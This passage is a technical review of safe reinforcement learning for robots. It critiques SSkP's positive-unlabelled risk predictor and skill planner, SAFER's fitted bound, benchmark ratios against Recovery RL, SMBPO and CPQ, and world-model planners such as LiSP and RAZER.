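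That 15% describes the recordings and may not hold for the robot's future behaviour. If the recordings contained twice as many accidents, the same flow would get a smaller η, although the robot would be no more dangerous. The policy can also concentrate on one part of the permitted range, and if the unsafe actions there earn the highest reward, more than 15% of its actions may cause violations. Even if the policy matched the recordings, a 15% rate would mean 7,500 violations over the 50,000 steps of a SAFER training run. The fitted bound is better understood as a way to exclude the worst actions than as a guarantee of safety.

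### SSkP: which skills count as unsafe

SSkP uses the latent skills of Pertsch and colleagues, in which one vector z stands for ten actions. Zhang and Guo train the risk predictor on pairs of a state and a skill. They label a pair positive, meaning unsafe, if the recorded robot committed a violation within H = 10 steps of the state, and leave all other pairs unlabelled.

Zhang and Guo pair every recorded state with a skill drawn from the skill prior, rather than one that the encoder extracts from the recorded actions. The encoder needs ten actions, and a fall ends the episode, so nearly all the states with a positive label are followed by too few actions. If they used the encoder where it works and the prior elsewhere, the predictor might learn to recognise how each skill was produced.

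As a result, the labels apply to skills that the recorded robot did not execute. Suppose the Hopper fell four steps after some state. The prior may propose a long stride there, or a step that would have restored its balance, and the pair is labelled unsafe either way. An unlabelled pair may likewise contain a skill that would have caused a fall.

The label depends on what happened in the recording, but the drawn skill depends only on the state, so the skill carries no information about the label once the state is known. An ideal predictor trained on these pairs would assign higher risk to dangerous states, but it would assign the same risk to every skill the prior might propose in a given state.

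A real network with limited data will still score skills differently, because the prior proposes different skills in different states. If a skill appears mostly shortly before falls, the predictor may rate it as risky in every state. This is sometimes right, but a step that restores balance could get the same rating, because the prior would propose it mostly when the robot is about to fall. So there is little reason to trust the predictor's ranking of the skills available in a given state before online learning begins.

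### Learning without confirmed safe examples

Zhang and Guo give two reasons for leaving pairs unlabelled instead of calling them safe. First, the recordings come from a competent person or agent and contain few violations. Second, a skill may bring the robot close to a fall without causing one within ten steps, and training the predictor on such a skill as a safe example would be misleading.

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from such data. Let λ be the class prior, the share of positives in the whole population of pairs. Let L₁(P) be the average loss on the known positives, −log(predicted risk), and let L₀ be the average loss from treating pairs as negative, −log(1 − predicted risk). With confirmed negatives N, the ordinary training loss would be

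λ · L₁(P) + (1 − λ) · L₀(N).

There are no confirmed negatives, but if the unlabelled set U is a random sample of the whole population, it is a mixture of the two classes:

L₀(U) = λ · L₀(P) + (1 − λ) · L₀(N).

Subtracting λ · L₀(P) from both sides gives the missing term. In effect, the method treats all unlabelled pairs as safe, then subtracts the loss that the hidden positives among them should have added.

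The difference L₀(U) − λ · L₀(P) should never be negative, because it estimates an average loss. With a flexible network it can be, as Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, point out. The network can memorise the known positives and predict a risk near 1 for each of them, which makes L₀(P) very large. To prevent the network from profiting from this, they clip the difference at zero. The loss that Zhang and Guo use is

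λ · L₁(P) + max(0, L₀(U) − λ · L₀(P)).

(They write a tolerance ξ that would allow slightly negative values, and set it to 0.)

If λ = 0.05, L₁(P) = 0.7, L₀(U) = 0.08 and L₀(P) = 1.2, the first term is 0.035 and the second is 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02, so the total is 0.055. If the predictor then becomes more confident about the positives it already recognises, L₀(P) might rise to 2 while the other losses stay roughly unchanged. The difference becomes 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. Clipping sets the second term to 0, so the total falls only to 0.035. Without clipping, it would fall to 0.015, and more confidence would lower it further.

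Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Without clipping, the training loss of a flexible network kept falling and became negative, while its performance on new digits got worse. The clipped network ended with a lower test loss than both the unclipped version and an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positive and 50 negative images.

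Besides clipping, their algorithm adjusts the network to raise the difference again when it is negative for a batch of data. Clipping alone cannot do this, because it replaces the difference with a constant zero, which has no slope. Only the first term then affects the update, and it pushes the predicted risk of the known positives still higher. Zhang and Guo describe minimising the clipped loss and do not mention the corrective step.

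### What the class prior does

If the loss is not clipped, the prediction that minimises it is λ times the ratio of a pair's density among the positives to its density among the unlabelled pairs. Doubling λ therefore doubles every predicted risk but doesn't change how the skills rank, as long as no prediction exceeds 1. SSkP's planner uses only this ranking, so a wrong λ should affect it less than a method that compares the predicted risk with a fixed limit.

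By the same formula, the unclipped loss falls without limit as the predicted risk approaches 1 if λ times the ratio of the densities exceeds 1. For example, a Hopper that leans at 40 degrees may occur in the recordings only just before a fall, so the state is common among the positives and almost absent from the unlabelled pairs. SSkP makes this failure more likely by removing the labelled positives from the unlabelled set, whereas Kiryo and colleagues assume that the unlabelled examples come from the whole population.

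The benchmark study *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) identifies a shift of this kind in the unlabelled data and proposes a correction. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pairs are unsafe, so λ is 5%, and that 300 of them carry a label. Removing the labelled pairs leaves 9,700, of which 200, or about 2.1%, are unsafe. A method that ignores the shift still subtracts 5% of L₀(P), which leaves 0.02 with the losses from the example above. Subtracting 2.1% would leave about 0.055, so the method gives too little weight to predicting low risk for safe skills.

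The value of λ is hard to estimate. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, explains that when few examples are labelled, the data alone cannot show whether positives are rare or are common but seldom labelled. λ can be estimated if the negative distribution is not a mixture that contains the positive distribution. This seems plausible for falls, since a robot that is almost on the ground will hardly ever recover. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that even under this condition, any estimate may converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

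Zhang and Guo write that one can estimate λ from the data, but they do not state the value they used. It is also not obvious what λ should measure in their setting. Every recorded violation produces positive labels, so under the labelling rule the recordings contain no hidden positives. Hidden positives exist only in a broader sense, as skills that would have caused a fall if the robot had executed them. These probably look different from the labelled positives, which come from the last ten steps before an actual fall, but the subtraction in the loss assumes that the two kinds are alike.

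Some labelled positives are also wrong, because the drawn skill might have prevented the fall. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016), which Zhang and Guo cite for estimating λ, allows for such errors if the labelled set contains a larger share of true positives than the unlabelled set. SSkP's pairs may well meet this condition, but its loss treats every labelled positive as correct.

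In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained a classifier to recognise whether a robot arm was succeeding at lifting an object, with demonstrations as positives and the robot's own attempts as unlabelled data. The classifier rated nearly everything a failure when the prior was low and a success when it was high. With a prior of 0.5, it classified both groups correctly. In SSkP, where positive means unsafe, setting the prior λ too low would make most skills look safe, and setting it too high would make most look dangerous.

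Xu and Denil also observe that the right prior changes during training because the robot's attempts improve, but they keep it fixed and leave a better treatment to future work. For SSkP, the share of unsafe pairs should shrink as the robot learns to stay upright, so a λ that fits the first episodes will later be too high. Falls may also become so rare that the predictor has few positives to learn from. Recent work such as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops losses for rare positives that are hard to tell from negatives, but SSkP uses the standard loss.

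### Choosing a skill by cross-entropy search

Once the predictor exists, SSkP can search for a skill with a low predicted risk. Zhang and Guo use the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates from a distribution and moves the distribution towards the best of them. The method needs only the predictor's output for each candidate, not its gradient. At every decision, the planner starts with the Gaussian distribution that the current policy gives for the state, and then does the following:

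1. It samples 512 skills from the Gaussian.
2. It computes the predicted risk of each one in the current state.
3. It keeps the 64 skills with the lowest predicted risk.
4. It sets the mean and variance of each of the ten latent coordinates to those of the 64 skills.

After six rounds, the planner samples one skill from the final Gaussian, the decoder turns it into ten actions, and the robot executes them. The planner does not check this skill before using it, but if the final Gaussian is narrow, the skill should be about as safe as the last 64, according to the predictor. The search takes 3,072 predictions but does not simulate the robot, since the predictor maps a state and a skill directly to a risk.

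In the 2025 preprint by Zhang and Guo, the algorithm box starts the search from the skill prior, but the text starts it from the policy, as does the 2026 journal version. They presumably intended the search to start from the policy. If it started from the prior, the policy would have no influence on what the robot does, and neither the prior nor the predictor depends on the new task's reward.

Six rounds can take the search far from the policy. Suppose the predicted risk depends on only one latent coordinate and falls steadily along it. The lowest-risk eighth of a normal sample lies on average 1.65 standard deviations from the sample's mean, and its standard deviation is 43% of the original. After six rounds, the search has moved about 2.9 of the policy's standard deviations, and its spread has shrunk to 0.6% of its initial value. The policy would choose a skill that extreme only about twice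 in a thousand decisions.

If the risk depends equally on all ten coordinates, the search goes further. Selection then narrows each coordinate only slightly, so the later rounds still take large steps. The total distance is about 8.9 standard deviations, while an ordinary sample from the policy is about 3.2 from the mean. The predicted risk of a real network will not keep falling in one direction forever, so the actual distances may be much shorter. But nothing in the planner stops it from entering regions where neither the predictor nor the decoder had any training data. A fixed range around the centre of the latent space, like the one SAFER uses to exclude unsafe actions, would keep SSkP's search from going that far.

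### What the planner leaves out

The search has no term for reward, so it chooses a skill with a predicted risk of 0.01% over one with 0.02%, even if the first makes the robot stand still and the second makes it run. Reward influences the choice only through the policy's Gaussian, which determines where the search begins. A planner with a risk limit could instead choose the most rewarding skill with a predicted risk below, say, 0.1%, but it would then depend on accurate probabilities and thus on the right λ.

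The planner also does not look beyond one skill. The label window is as long as a skill, so a leap that unbalances the Hopper and causes a fall three steps into the next skill may not be labelled unsafe. Hidden positives in the unlabelled data are meant to cover such cases, but the loss only assumes what share of the data they make up and does not identify which pairs they are. SSkP cannot compare sequences of skills because it has no world model to predict the state after each skill.

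SSkP's planner does not use CVaR. Because the cost is 0 or 1, CVaR would help only if applied to uncertainty about the predicted probability. SSkP trains a single network, so it cannot distinguish a skill known to end in a fall 2% of the time from an unfamiliar skill for which 2% is a guess. Training several networks separately would give some indication of this uncertainty, and a planner could then apply CVaR by averaging the highest of their estimates.

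SSkP sets no limit on the risk it accepts. If the Hopper is already tipping over and the predictor gives every skill a risk of at least 60%, the planner still picks one for the robot to execute. Zhang and Guo call the procedure a heuristic and prove no bound on the number of violations. Any bound would have to account for the predictor's tendency to underestimate the risk of the skills that the search selects.

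### Learning from the robot's own falls

While the robot trains, SSkP updates both the predictor and the policy. The policy learns from the executed skill, the sum of the rewards it earned and the state it led to. SSkP trains the policy using soft actor-critic with a penalty for diverging from the skill prior, much as Pertsch and colleagues do. The policy's objective does not include the safety cost, so a fall affects the policy only by ending the episode and losing the rewards that would have followed. Safety therefore depends mostly on the planner.

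Each executed skill also gives the predictor new state-skill pairs. If a skill runs for all ten steps without a fall, SSkP adds ten unlabelled pairs. The first contains the initial state and the executed skill, and the other nine contain the intermediate states, each with a new skill from the prior. If the robot falls at the fourth action, SSkP adds four positive pairs, and again only the first contains the executed skill. Over a run of one million steps, therefore, only about one new label in ten describes the outcome of the skill it is attached to. These are the labels that can teach the predictor to distinguish between skills in the same state.

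The online rule also labels fewer states as unsafe than the rule for the recordings does. In the recordings, up to ten states before a fall yield positive pairs, but online only the states since the start of the current skill do. A fall at the third action therefore yields three positive pairs and leaves the seven earlier states unlabelled. If falls are equally likely at each of the ten actions, an average of 5.5 states per fall are labelled positive. Positive-unlabelled learning can tolerate missing labels, but the share of hidden positives differs between the two sources, and the loss uses the same λ for both.

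SSkP could make more use of successful executions. When the robot executes a skill without falling, that is direct evidence that the skill was safe over those ten steps, yet SSkP puts the state-skill pair in the unlabelled set with skills that nobody has tried. Xu and Denil outline a loss that combines confirmed positives, confirmed negatives and unlabelled data. With such a loss, SSkP could count skills executed without a fall as negatives and keep sampled but untried skills unlabelled, but it could no longer treat near misses as possibly unsafe.

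Underestimates of risk are easier to correct than overestimates because the planner chooses which skills the robot tries. If the predictor underestimates a skill's risk, the planner tends to choose that skill, the robot eventually falls, and the new positive pair raises the estimate. If the predictor overestimates the risk, the planner avoids the skill, and the robot rarely collects data that would lower the estimate. The predictor therefore learns about dangerous skills mainly from the training-time violations it is supposed to prevent, while overestimates may persist and keep the robot from useful behaviour.

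## Training comparisons that count safety violations

Slack and colleagues counted safety violations during training and compared SAFER mainly with PARROT, another action model trained on recordings. Zhang and Guo also counted violations during training, but compared SSkP with flat methods.

### Lifting objects out of containers

SAFER's test imitates the game Operation, in which players lift small objects out of narrow openings without touching the sides. Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container made to fit it. Every time step in which the arm touches the container counts as a violation, so the totals measure time in contact, not the number of separate contacts. The arm receives a reward of −1 per step until it succeeds and 1 when it does, so the reward does not penalize contact.

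A scripted controller with added random noise first produced at least a million steps of recordings, labeled for violations and success. SAFER and PARROT then each trained online for 50,000 steps on each of six harder tasks. SAFER used a latent range fitted to allow at most 15% unsafe actions. The table gives average success rates and total violations, with standard deviations for the violations.

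| Task | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 21.0% | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 610 ± 184 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 87.4% | 307 ± 291 | 51 ± 61 |
| 3 | 25.7% | 89.3% | 13 ± 21 | 10 ± 14 |
| 4 | 16.1% | 28.1% | 541 ± 461 | 455 ± 470 |
| 5 | 33.9% | 54.4% | 2,414 ± 314 | 1,707 ± 292 |
| 6 | 6.3% | 83.3% | 932 ± 844 | 7 ± 9 |

SAFER had fewer violations and a higher success rate in all six tasks. Violations were 90% lower in task 1 and 99% lower in task 6, but only 16% lower in task 4. In tasks 3 and 4, this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Task 1 accounted for about three quarters of the total difference in violations across the six tasks.

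SAFER's arm has to reach inside the container to succeed, and it did so in more than 80% of attempts in tasks 2, 3 and 6, so it did not keep its violation count low by staying away from the container. PARROT's arm never succeeded in task 1, although it touched the container in 12.7% of its time steps.

The 15% limit probably explains little of this. It would have allowed 7,500 violations per task, and PARROT, which had no limit fitted to unsafe actions, also stayed below that number on every task. Slack and colleagues tested the limit separately by drawing random actions from SAFER's model, with ranges fitted for 0%, 15%, 30% and 45% unsafe actions. They judged the limits well calibrated because the observed share of unsafe actions stayed below them. That result may not hold for a trained policy, which does not choose actions at random.

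The limit was set at 15% because this balanced success and safety well. The reported results for different limits come from task 5, which is also one of the six evaluation tasks. With a much tighter range, the arm had few violations on that task but rarely succeeded, because it could not explore enough.

### Different information about harm

PARROT was trained only on safe actions from successful attempts, while SAFER also learned from actions labelled unsafe. PARROT could not have made good use of the unsafe actions, because its training can only make recorded actions more likely. When Slack and colleagues added unsafe actions from successful attempts to PARROT's data, PARROT had more violations per step and succeeded less often.

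PARROT's violations rose sharply early in training, when a policy depends most on the actions its prior makes likely. This fits the earlier finding that PARROT assigns high likelihood to unsafe actions absent from its training data. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a learned prior should be trained on examples of unsafe behavior, but weaker evidence for SAFER's way of using them, since the two methods differ in both training data and design.

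SAFER's lower violation counts depend both on its model, which was trained on accidents, and on the policy that learns which of the model's actions to use. Another method in the test, Prior Explore, took 90% of its actions from the same model and the rest from an ordinary learning agent. It had between 2,240 and 6,203 violations per task and never succeeded in more than 3% of attempts.

Slack and colleagues left out methods that need a safety signal during online learning, because they assume the robot has none. That is reasonable, but they could have included a flat method that learned a risk predictor from the labelled recordings and kept it fixed online. It would have had the same information as SAFER. The six evaluation tasks also belong to the set of 40 that supplied the recordings, so SAFER and PARROT may both have already learned from examples of them. That would not favour SAFER over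 PARROT, but it could make both look better than they would on new tasks.

### Three flat methods for legged robots

Zhang and Guo compared SSkP with methods that do use a safety signal online. They trained each method online for one million steps on the four simulated robots from Thomas and colleagues: Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. An episode ends in a violation when the Cheetah's head touches the ground or when one of the other robots falls. Zhang and Guo reported averages over five runs in the journal version and over three runs in their 2025 preprint, but the averages are the same to two decimals, so one of the run counts is probably a mistake.

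Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide control between two policies. A task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while a recovery policy tries only to avoid violations. A safety critic, which is a risk predictor for single actions, determines which of them acts. It learns the value

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s is a violation, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the task policy proposes an action with a Q above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings that contain violations, then continue to learn online.

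For this to work, the task policy's training data needs a correction. Suppose the task policy proposes a long leap and the recovery policy replaces it with a small step. If the task policy learned only that the small step was safe, it might keep proposing the leap. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome as if the leap had caused it, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes the leap. Without this relabelling, their agent rarely completed its task.

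The discount γ_risk determines how early the critic can give a warning. For the Hopper, Thomas and colleagues tuned Recovery RL to a γ_risk of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. If a fall is certain, Q is 0.6 one step before it, 0.36 two steps before and 0.216 three steps before, so the recovery policy takes over at most two steps before the fall. Their settings for the other robots allow between one and three steps.

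A warning this late may be of little use to a robot that is already off balance. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their method on different tasks and found a similar problem in several. In a task where a simulated arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, at least 95% of violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it. SSkP's predictor is trained on falls up to ten steps ahead, so in principle it can give an earlier warning, but the robot can act on that warning only when it chooses its next skill.

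SMBPO, the method of Thomas and colleagues, uses no recordings. During training, it fits several neural networks that predict the next state and reward, and uses them to simulate short continuations from states the robot has visited. The engineer supplies a test that identifies falls among the predicted states. After a predicted fall, the simulated robot receives a reward of −C at every further step, so the policy can learn to avoid some falls before they happen.

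Thomas and colleagues derive how large C must be. If every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, then it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed about 0.106. An unsafe course of action can then earn at most 1 per step for ten steps before it loses C at every later step, which is worse in total than standing still forever for a reward of 0. The safety theorem assumes that the agent plans for the worst of the states its models predict. In practice, planning for the average worked better, so the theorem does not cover the version that Thomas and colleagues tested.

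CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning) was designed for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings. It trains a critic to estimate cost and uses those estimates to exclude potentially unsafe states from policy training. Zhang and Guo first trained CPQ on the same recordings as SSkP, then continued training it online.

### Reward per step divided by violations

Zhang and Guo score each run by dividing its average reward per time step by the number of violations and multiplying by 1,000. The ± values are presumably standard deviations over the five runs.

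| Environment | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the highest average in Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, and SMBPO has the highest in Ant. With five runs per method, SSkP leads its closest rival by about 1.3 standard errors in Cheetah and 1.4 in Hopper, less than the two standard errors commonly used as a rough threshold for ruling out chance. Its lead of 0.01 in Humanoid is negligible. SMBPO's lead in Ant is only half a standard error, so SSkP doesn't clearly lose there. The evidence is stronger for some comparisons, such as SSkP's lead over SMBPO in Hopper, which is about three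 standard errors.

The ratio cannot show whether a method is safe. A robot scores 10 if it earns 2 points of reward per step and falls 200 times, if it earns 4 points and falls 400 times, or if it earns 0.5 points and falls 50 times. Only the last is acceptable to an engineer whose robot breaks after 100 falls, while the second may well be the best for someone who trains in simulation.

A method can get a good ratio without learning to run well. SMBPO has the best ratio in Ant, although Zhang and Guo observe that it failed to learn a good policy there. Since its reward was lower than SSkP's, it must have fallen much less often. CPQ also failed to learn and had the fewest violations overall, but its ratio is the lowest in three environments. A method with little reward and few falls can therefore rank high or low, depending on the exact amounts of each.

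Averaging the ratio over runs distorts the comparison further, because runs with unusually few falls count heavily. Suppose two runs both earn 2 points per step, one with 50 falls and the other with 200. Their ratios are 40 and 10, which average 25, but a run with the same reward and the average number of falls, 125, would score 16. A method whose number of falls varies widely between runs can therefore score better than a consistent one with the same average reward and average number of falls. This is a concern in Ant, where the standard deviations are large.

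The score also depends on how long training lasts. If a robot earns reward and falls at constant rates, doubling the number of steps leaves its reward per step unchanged but doubles its falls, which halves the score. This would affect comparisons with studies that used a different training length, but all four methods in the table trained online for the same number of steps.

Thananjeyan and colleagues had used a similar measure, the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to both to avoid dividing by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next-best method in simulation and 3 times better on a physical surgical robot. The ratio alone can't support a claim about safety, because it can rise without any drop in violations, but they also published the two counts separately. In the block task, for example, the version of Recovery RL that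 plans with a learned world model had more successes and fewer violations than every rival.

### Where SSkP's advantage comes from

Zhang and Guo also plot reward and violations separately in an appendix. They describe SSkP's violations in Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid as comparable to those of the next-best method, excluding CPQ, so SSkP's advantage in these environments is in reward. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that SSkP earns much higher rewards than Recovery RL with fewer violations in all four environments.

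The appendix first describes SSkP's reward in Cheetah as comparable to that of Recovery RL and SMBPO, but then lists Cheetah among the environments where SSkP earns more. If reward and violations are both about the same, SSkP's higher ratio in Cheetah reflects small differences in one or both. SSkP's advantage is clearest in Hopper, where it earns more reward with a similar number of falls.

Higher reward at the same number of falls is still valuable. If a robot can fall only 500 times during training, an engineer wants the best policy it can learn within those 500 falls. The main plots allow this comparison because they show reward against accumulated violations, and SSkP does well on them in most environments. But this result doesn't show that SSkP makes a fixed amount of exploration safer. That would require clearly fewer falls over the million steps, and in three environments the number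 is only comparable.

The results also differ somewhat from those of Thomas and colleagues, who found that SMBPO performed as well as or better than several methods, including Recovery RL, with far fewer violations. In Zhang and Guo's comparison, Recovery RL performs about as well as SMBPO in Cheetah and Humanoid and better in Hopper. This may be because Recovery RL started with recordings from a well-trained agent, in which case a flat method can also benefit considerably from such data. Differences in tuning could also explain the discrepancy.

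### The falls behind the demonstrations

The results leave out the falls of the SMBPO agent that produced SSkP's recordings. That agent trained for ten million steps, ten times SSkP's online budget, and the number of times it fell is unknown. If its settings matched those of the SMBPO runs in the comparison, its first million steps should have produced, on average, as many falls as one of those runs. It then trained for another nine million steps, so including its falls would put SSkP's total above SMBPO's even if SSkP itself never fell.

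Leaving out the demonstrator's falls affects the comparison with SMBPO much more than the other two. Recovery RL and CPQ also learned from the recordings, so counting those falls would add the same number to both of them and to SSkP. SSkP has a higher average ratio than Recovery RL in all four environments, which is probably the fairest evidence in its favour, although none of the four differences reaches two standard errors. SMBPO has a different advantage, because the engineer gives it a test for recognising falls in predicted states, but providing that test causes no falls.

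The omission is reasonable when recordings already exist, as in a factory with years of logs from human operators. SMBPO is still a fair comparison in that case, because it shows what the factory could achieve without its logs.

The omission is harder to justify if engineers have to train another agent to produce the recordings. In Zhang and Guo's experiment, that agent had presumably already learned the same task as SSkP, running forward with the same robot. Engineers who had such an agent could use it or continue its training instead of training a new one from its recordings.

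Making recordings can reduce the total number of falls if they help with many later tasks. If producing them takes 2,000 falls and each later task then needs 100 fewer falls than with a flat method, 20 tasks make up for the initial falls. Zhang and Guo did not test this kind of reuse. Slack and colleagues came closer by using a single set of recordings for all six of their grasping tasks. However, their method, SAFER, cannot learn from safe recordings alone, and they acknowledge that it may be difficult to use where nobody has recorded failures and a simulator cannot produce them.

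Thananjeyan and colleagues were more open about the violations in their data and reported how many there were. In their first navigation task, 455 of the 8,000 recorded transitions contained a violation, while the trained agent almost never committed one online, so nearly all the violations happened before the online count began. For the surgical robot, 649 of 6,000 transitions contained a violation. The researchers produced these deliberately by guiding the instrument towards the nearest obstacle.

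They argue that such violations are acceptable because people can design or supervise them, unlike a learning agent's uncontrolled accidents. This is convincing for a robot arm that touches an obstacle slowly, but less so for a two-legged robot, which may be damaged by any fall. Counting violations treats a gentle, supervised touch and a hard collision as equal. Weighting them by severity would give the supervised data the lower weight it may deserve.

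The amount of data also matters when people have to collect it. Recovery RL still performed well on the block task with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. If violations occurred at the same rate, the smaller set would contain only about 18 of them. SSkP depended more on the amount of data. With half of its 100,000 transitions, its ratio fell from 23.54 to 19.30 in Ant and from 8.86 to 7.96 in Hopper. With a tenth of them, it fell to 10.06 and 4.94, below all three competing methods in both environments. In that comparison, Recovery RL and CPQ had the full set of recordings, but SMBPO had none.

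## Experiments that predict a skill's outcome before acting

SSkP's risk predictor estimates a probability directly from a state and a skill, and it learns about dangerous skills mostly from falls. A planner with a world model can simulate the skill instead. For a ten-action Hopper skill, the model predicts the next state from the current state and the first action, then predicts each later state from the previous prediction and the next action. A cost model labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe, and the skill's predicted cost is the number of unsafe states. The robot doesn't need to have executed the skill before, as long as the model has learned from enough similar states and actions.

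### From simulated trajectories to a risk score

One simulated trajectory, or rollout, gives only one predicted cost. To estimate CVaR, the planner has to repeat the rollout many times, each time with different random noise or a different network from an ensemble. Suppose each step in a forbidden area has a cost of 1, violations do not end the episode, and 3 of 100 rollouts enter the area, for 8, 9 and 10 steps. The expected cost is 0.27. The CVaR at α = 5% is 5.4, the average cost of the worst five rollouts, which are these three and two with zero cost.

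With 100 rollouts of ten steps for each candidate skill, the calculation would increase SSkP's search from 3,072 predictions per decision to about three million. Using only 20 rollouts reduces the computation, but the worst 5% is then a single rollout.

Errors also build up within a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most e, and that the model enlarges any difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. After H steps the error is at most

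e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

With e = 1 mm and L = 1.2, this is 26 mm after ten steps and 187 mm after twenty. With L = 1, it would be 10 mm and 20 mm. A robot that is about to tip over amplifies small differences, so predictions are likely to be worst where the planner most needs them. Longer skills reduce the number of decisions the planner has to make, but they also make its predictions less reliable.

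*DynoPlan* (2019) describes an early version of the idea. Each option has its own dynamics model. A controller unrolls all the models and switches to the option whose predicted future states have the highest expected value, which gives no extra weight to rare, bad outcomes.

### Planning over skills without resets

In *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of planning to robots that are not reset after a fall. They first trained Hoppers with two standard algorithms until the Hoppers hopped well, then continued training without resets, and all of them failed. The researchers attribute the failures to sink states, such as lying on the ground, which an agent can hardly escape.

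Their method, Lifelong Skill Planning (LiSP), discovers skills without any task reward. A skill z earns

log [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ],

where q is a learned probability density for the next state s′ and the zᵢ are 16 randomly drawn skills. A skill that makes the next state four times as likely as the random skills do on average earns log 4, or about 1.4. The reward therefore favours skills with predictable and distinctive effects, whether or not these are harmful. When LiSP learns from recordings, it replaces the reward with a fixed penalty wherever the four networks of its world model disagree too much, which keeps the skills in familiar territory.

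The planner looks 180 steps ahead and holds each skill for three steps, so a plan contains 60 skills. It tries 400 plans in each of ten rounds, moving towards those with the highest predicted reward. This requires 720,000 predicted steps for every real one, not counting the repeats needed to average over the ensemble. The robot then executes one action and plans again, so it can abandon a skill after a single step. LiSP therefore avoids the main structural danger of latent skills.

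For the Hopper, Lu and colleagues compared the world model's error on actions from the skills with its error on random actions. Most errors were similar in size, but some for random actions were far larger. A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to choose actions for which such errors make the prediction too optimistic. Planning 180 steps ahead over single actions failed. After learning only from recordings, LiSP scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on three hopping tasks, while the action planner with the same horizon scored between 0.27 and 0.49. Height accounts for 80% of the weight in this score, so a high value means the robot mostly stayed upright.

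This is a good argument that skills can make planning safer, since they limit the planner to actions whose effects the model can predict. It has less to do with how long skills last, because LiSP's skills choose every action from the current state, and a flat planner restricted to familiar actions might get much of the same benefit.

Skills showed less advantage in preventing accidents. Lu and colleagues tested agents in a two-dimensional grid with pits that trapped them until the researchers rearranged the pits, which they did every 100 steps. They counted how often the agent got stuck during training. All the model-based methods easily avoided the pits, including the one that planned over single actions, so a world model was enough. In an appendix, the researchers suggest that LiSP's skills make the agent safer by steering around the pits in a way that planning over actions would not, but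 the counts do not support this.

Lu and colleagues also observed that accurate long-horizon planning helped more than explicit risk aversion or a cost constraint. They attribute this to the risk in their tasks, which came more from the agent's ignorance than from chance.

### Separating noise from ignorance

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) treats the two kinds of risk differently. Its planner, RAZER (risk-averse zero-order trajectory optimisation), needs no gradients. It uses the cross-entropy method to search over sequences of single actions, whereas SSkP uses that method to search over skills. Five networks each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variances measure noise, and the disagreement between the networks measures ignorance. RAZER adds a penalty for noise and a bonus for ignorance, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar situations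 and avoids those the networks predict to be noisy. It also adds a large penalty for every predicted step at which the probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a limit.

In one test, the agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges, the shortest of which was exposed to gusts of wind. PETS, a planner that considered only average cost, reached the goal in 58% of attempts. With the same learned model, RAZER reached it in up to 96%, although setting its noise penalty too high made the agent very slow. In another test, a simulated Cheetah learned its world model from scratch over 45,000 steps while keeping its body below a height limit. RAZER rarely broke the limit and did so far less often than PETS, even though PETS also had a penalty for predicted violations. This is evidence that risk information reduces violations during training even when the agent uses no learned skills.

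RAZER can miss rare outcomes when it estimates the violation probability, because it fits a Gaussian to the rollouts. Suppose 99% of predicted positions are at 0 and 1% are at 10, inside a forbidden region from 9 to 11. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the estimated probability of entering the region is practically zero. A CVaR score computed directly from the rollouts would still account for the 1%.

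The parts needed for a planner that scores learned skills by CVaR therefore exist, but in separate methods. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses samples to enforce CVaR constraints, but optimises trajectories without learned skills. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) trains single policies, and *MRS* (2025) has a controller that learns which skill length suits each state. One search for work from 2025 and 2026 that selects learned skills by CVaR found none, but such a method may still exist.

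### Imagined rollouts as a training signal

In ITES, the method of Gorbov and colleagues, the skill is the low-level policy's attempt to reach a subgoal. The high-level policy sets a new subgoal every 20 steps in the harder tasks and every 10 in the easier ones. It learns by minimising

−Q + β₁ · A − β₂ · P_safe + λ · Q_c.

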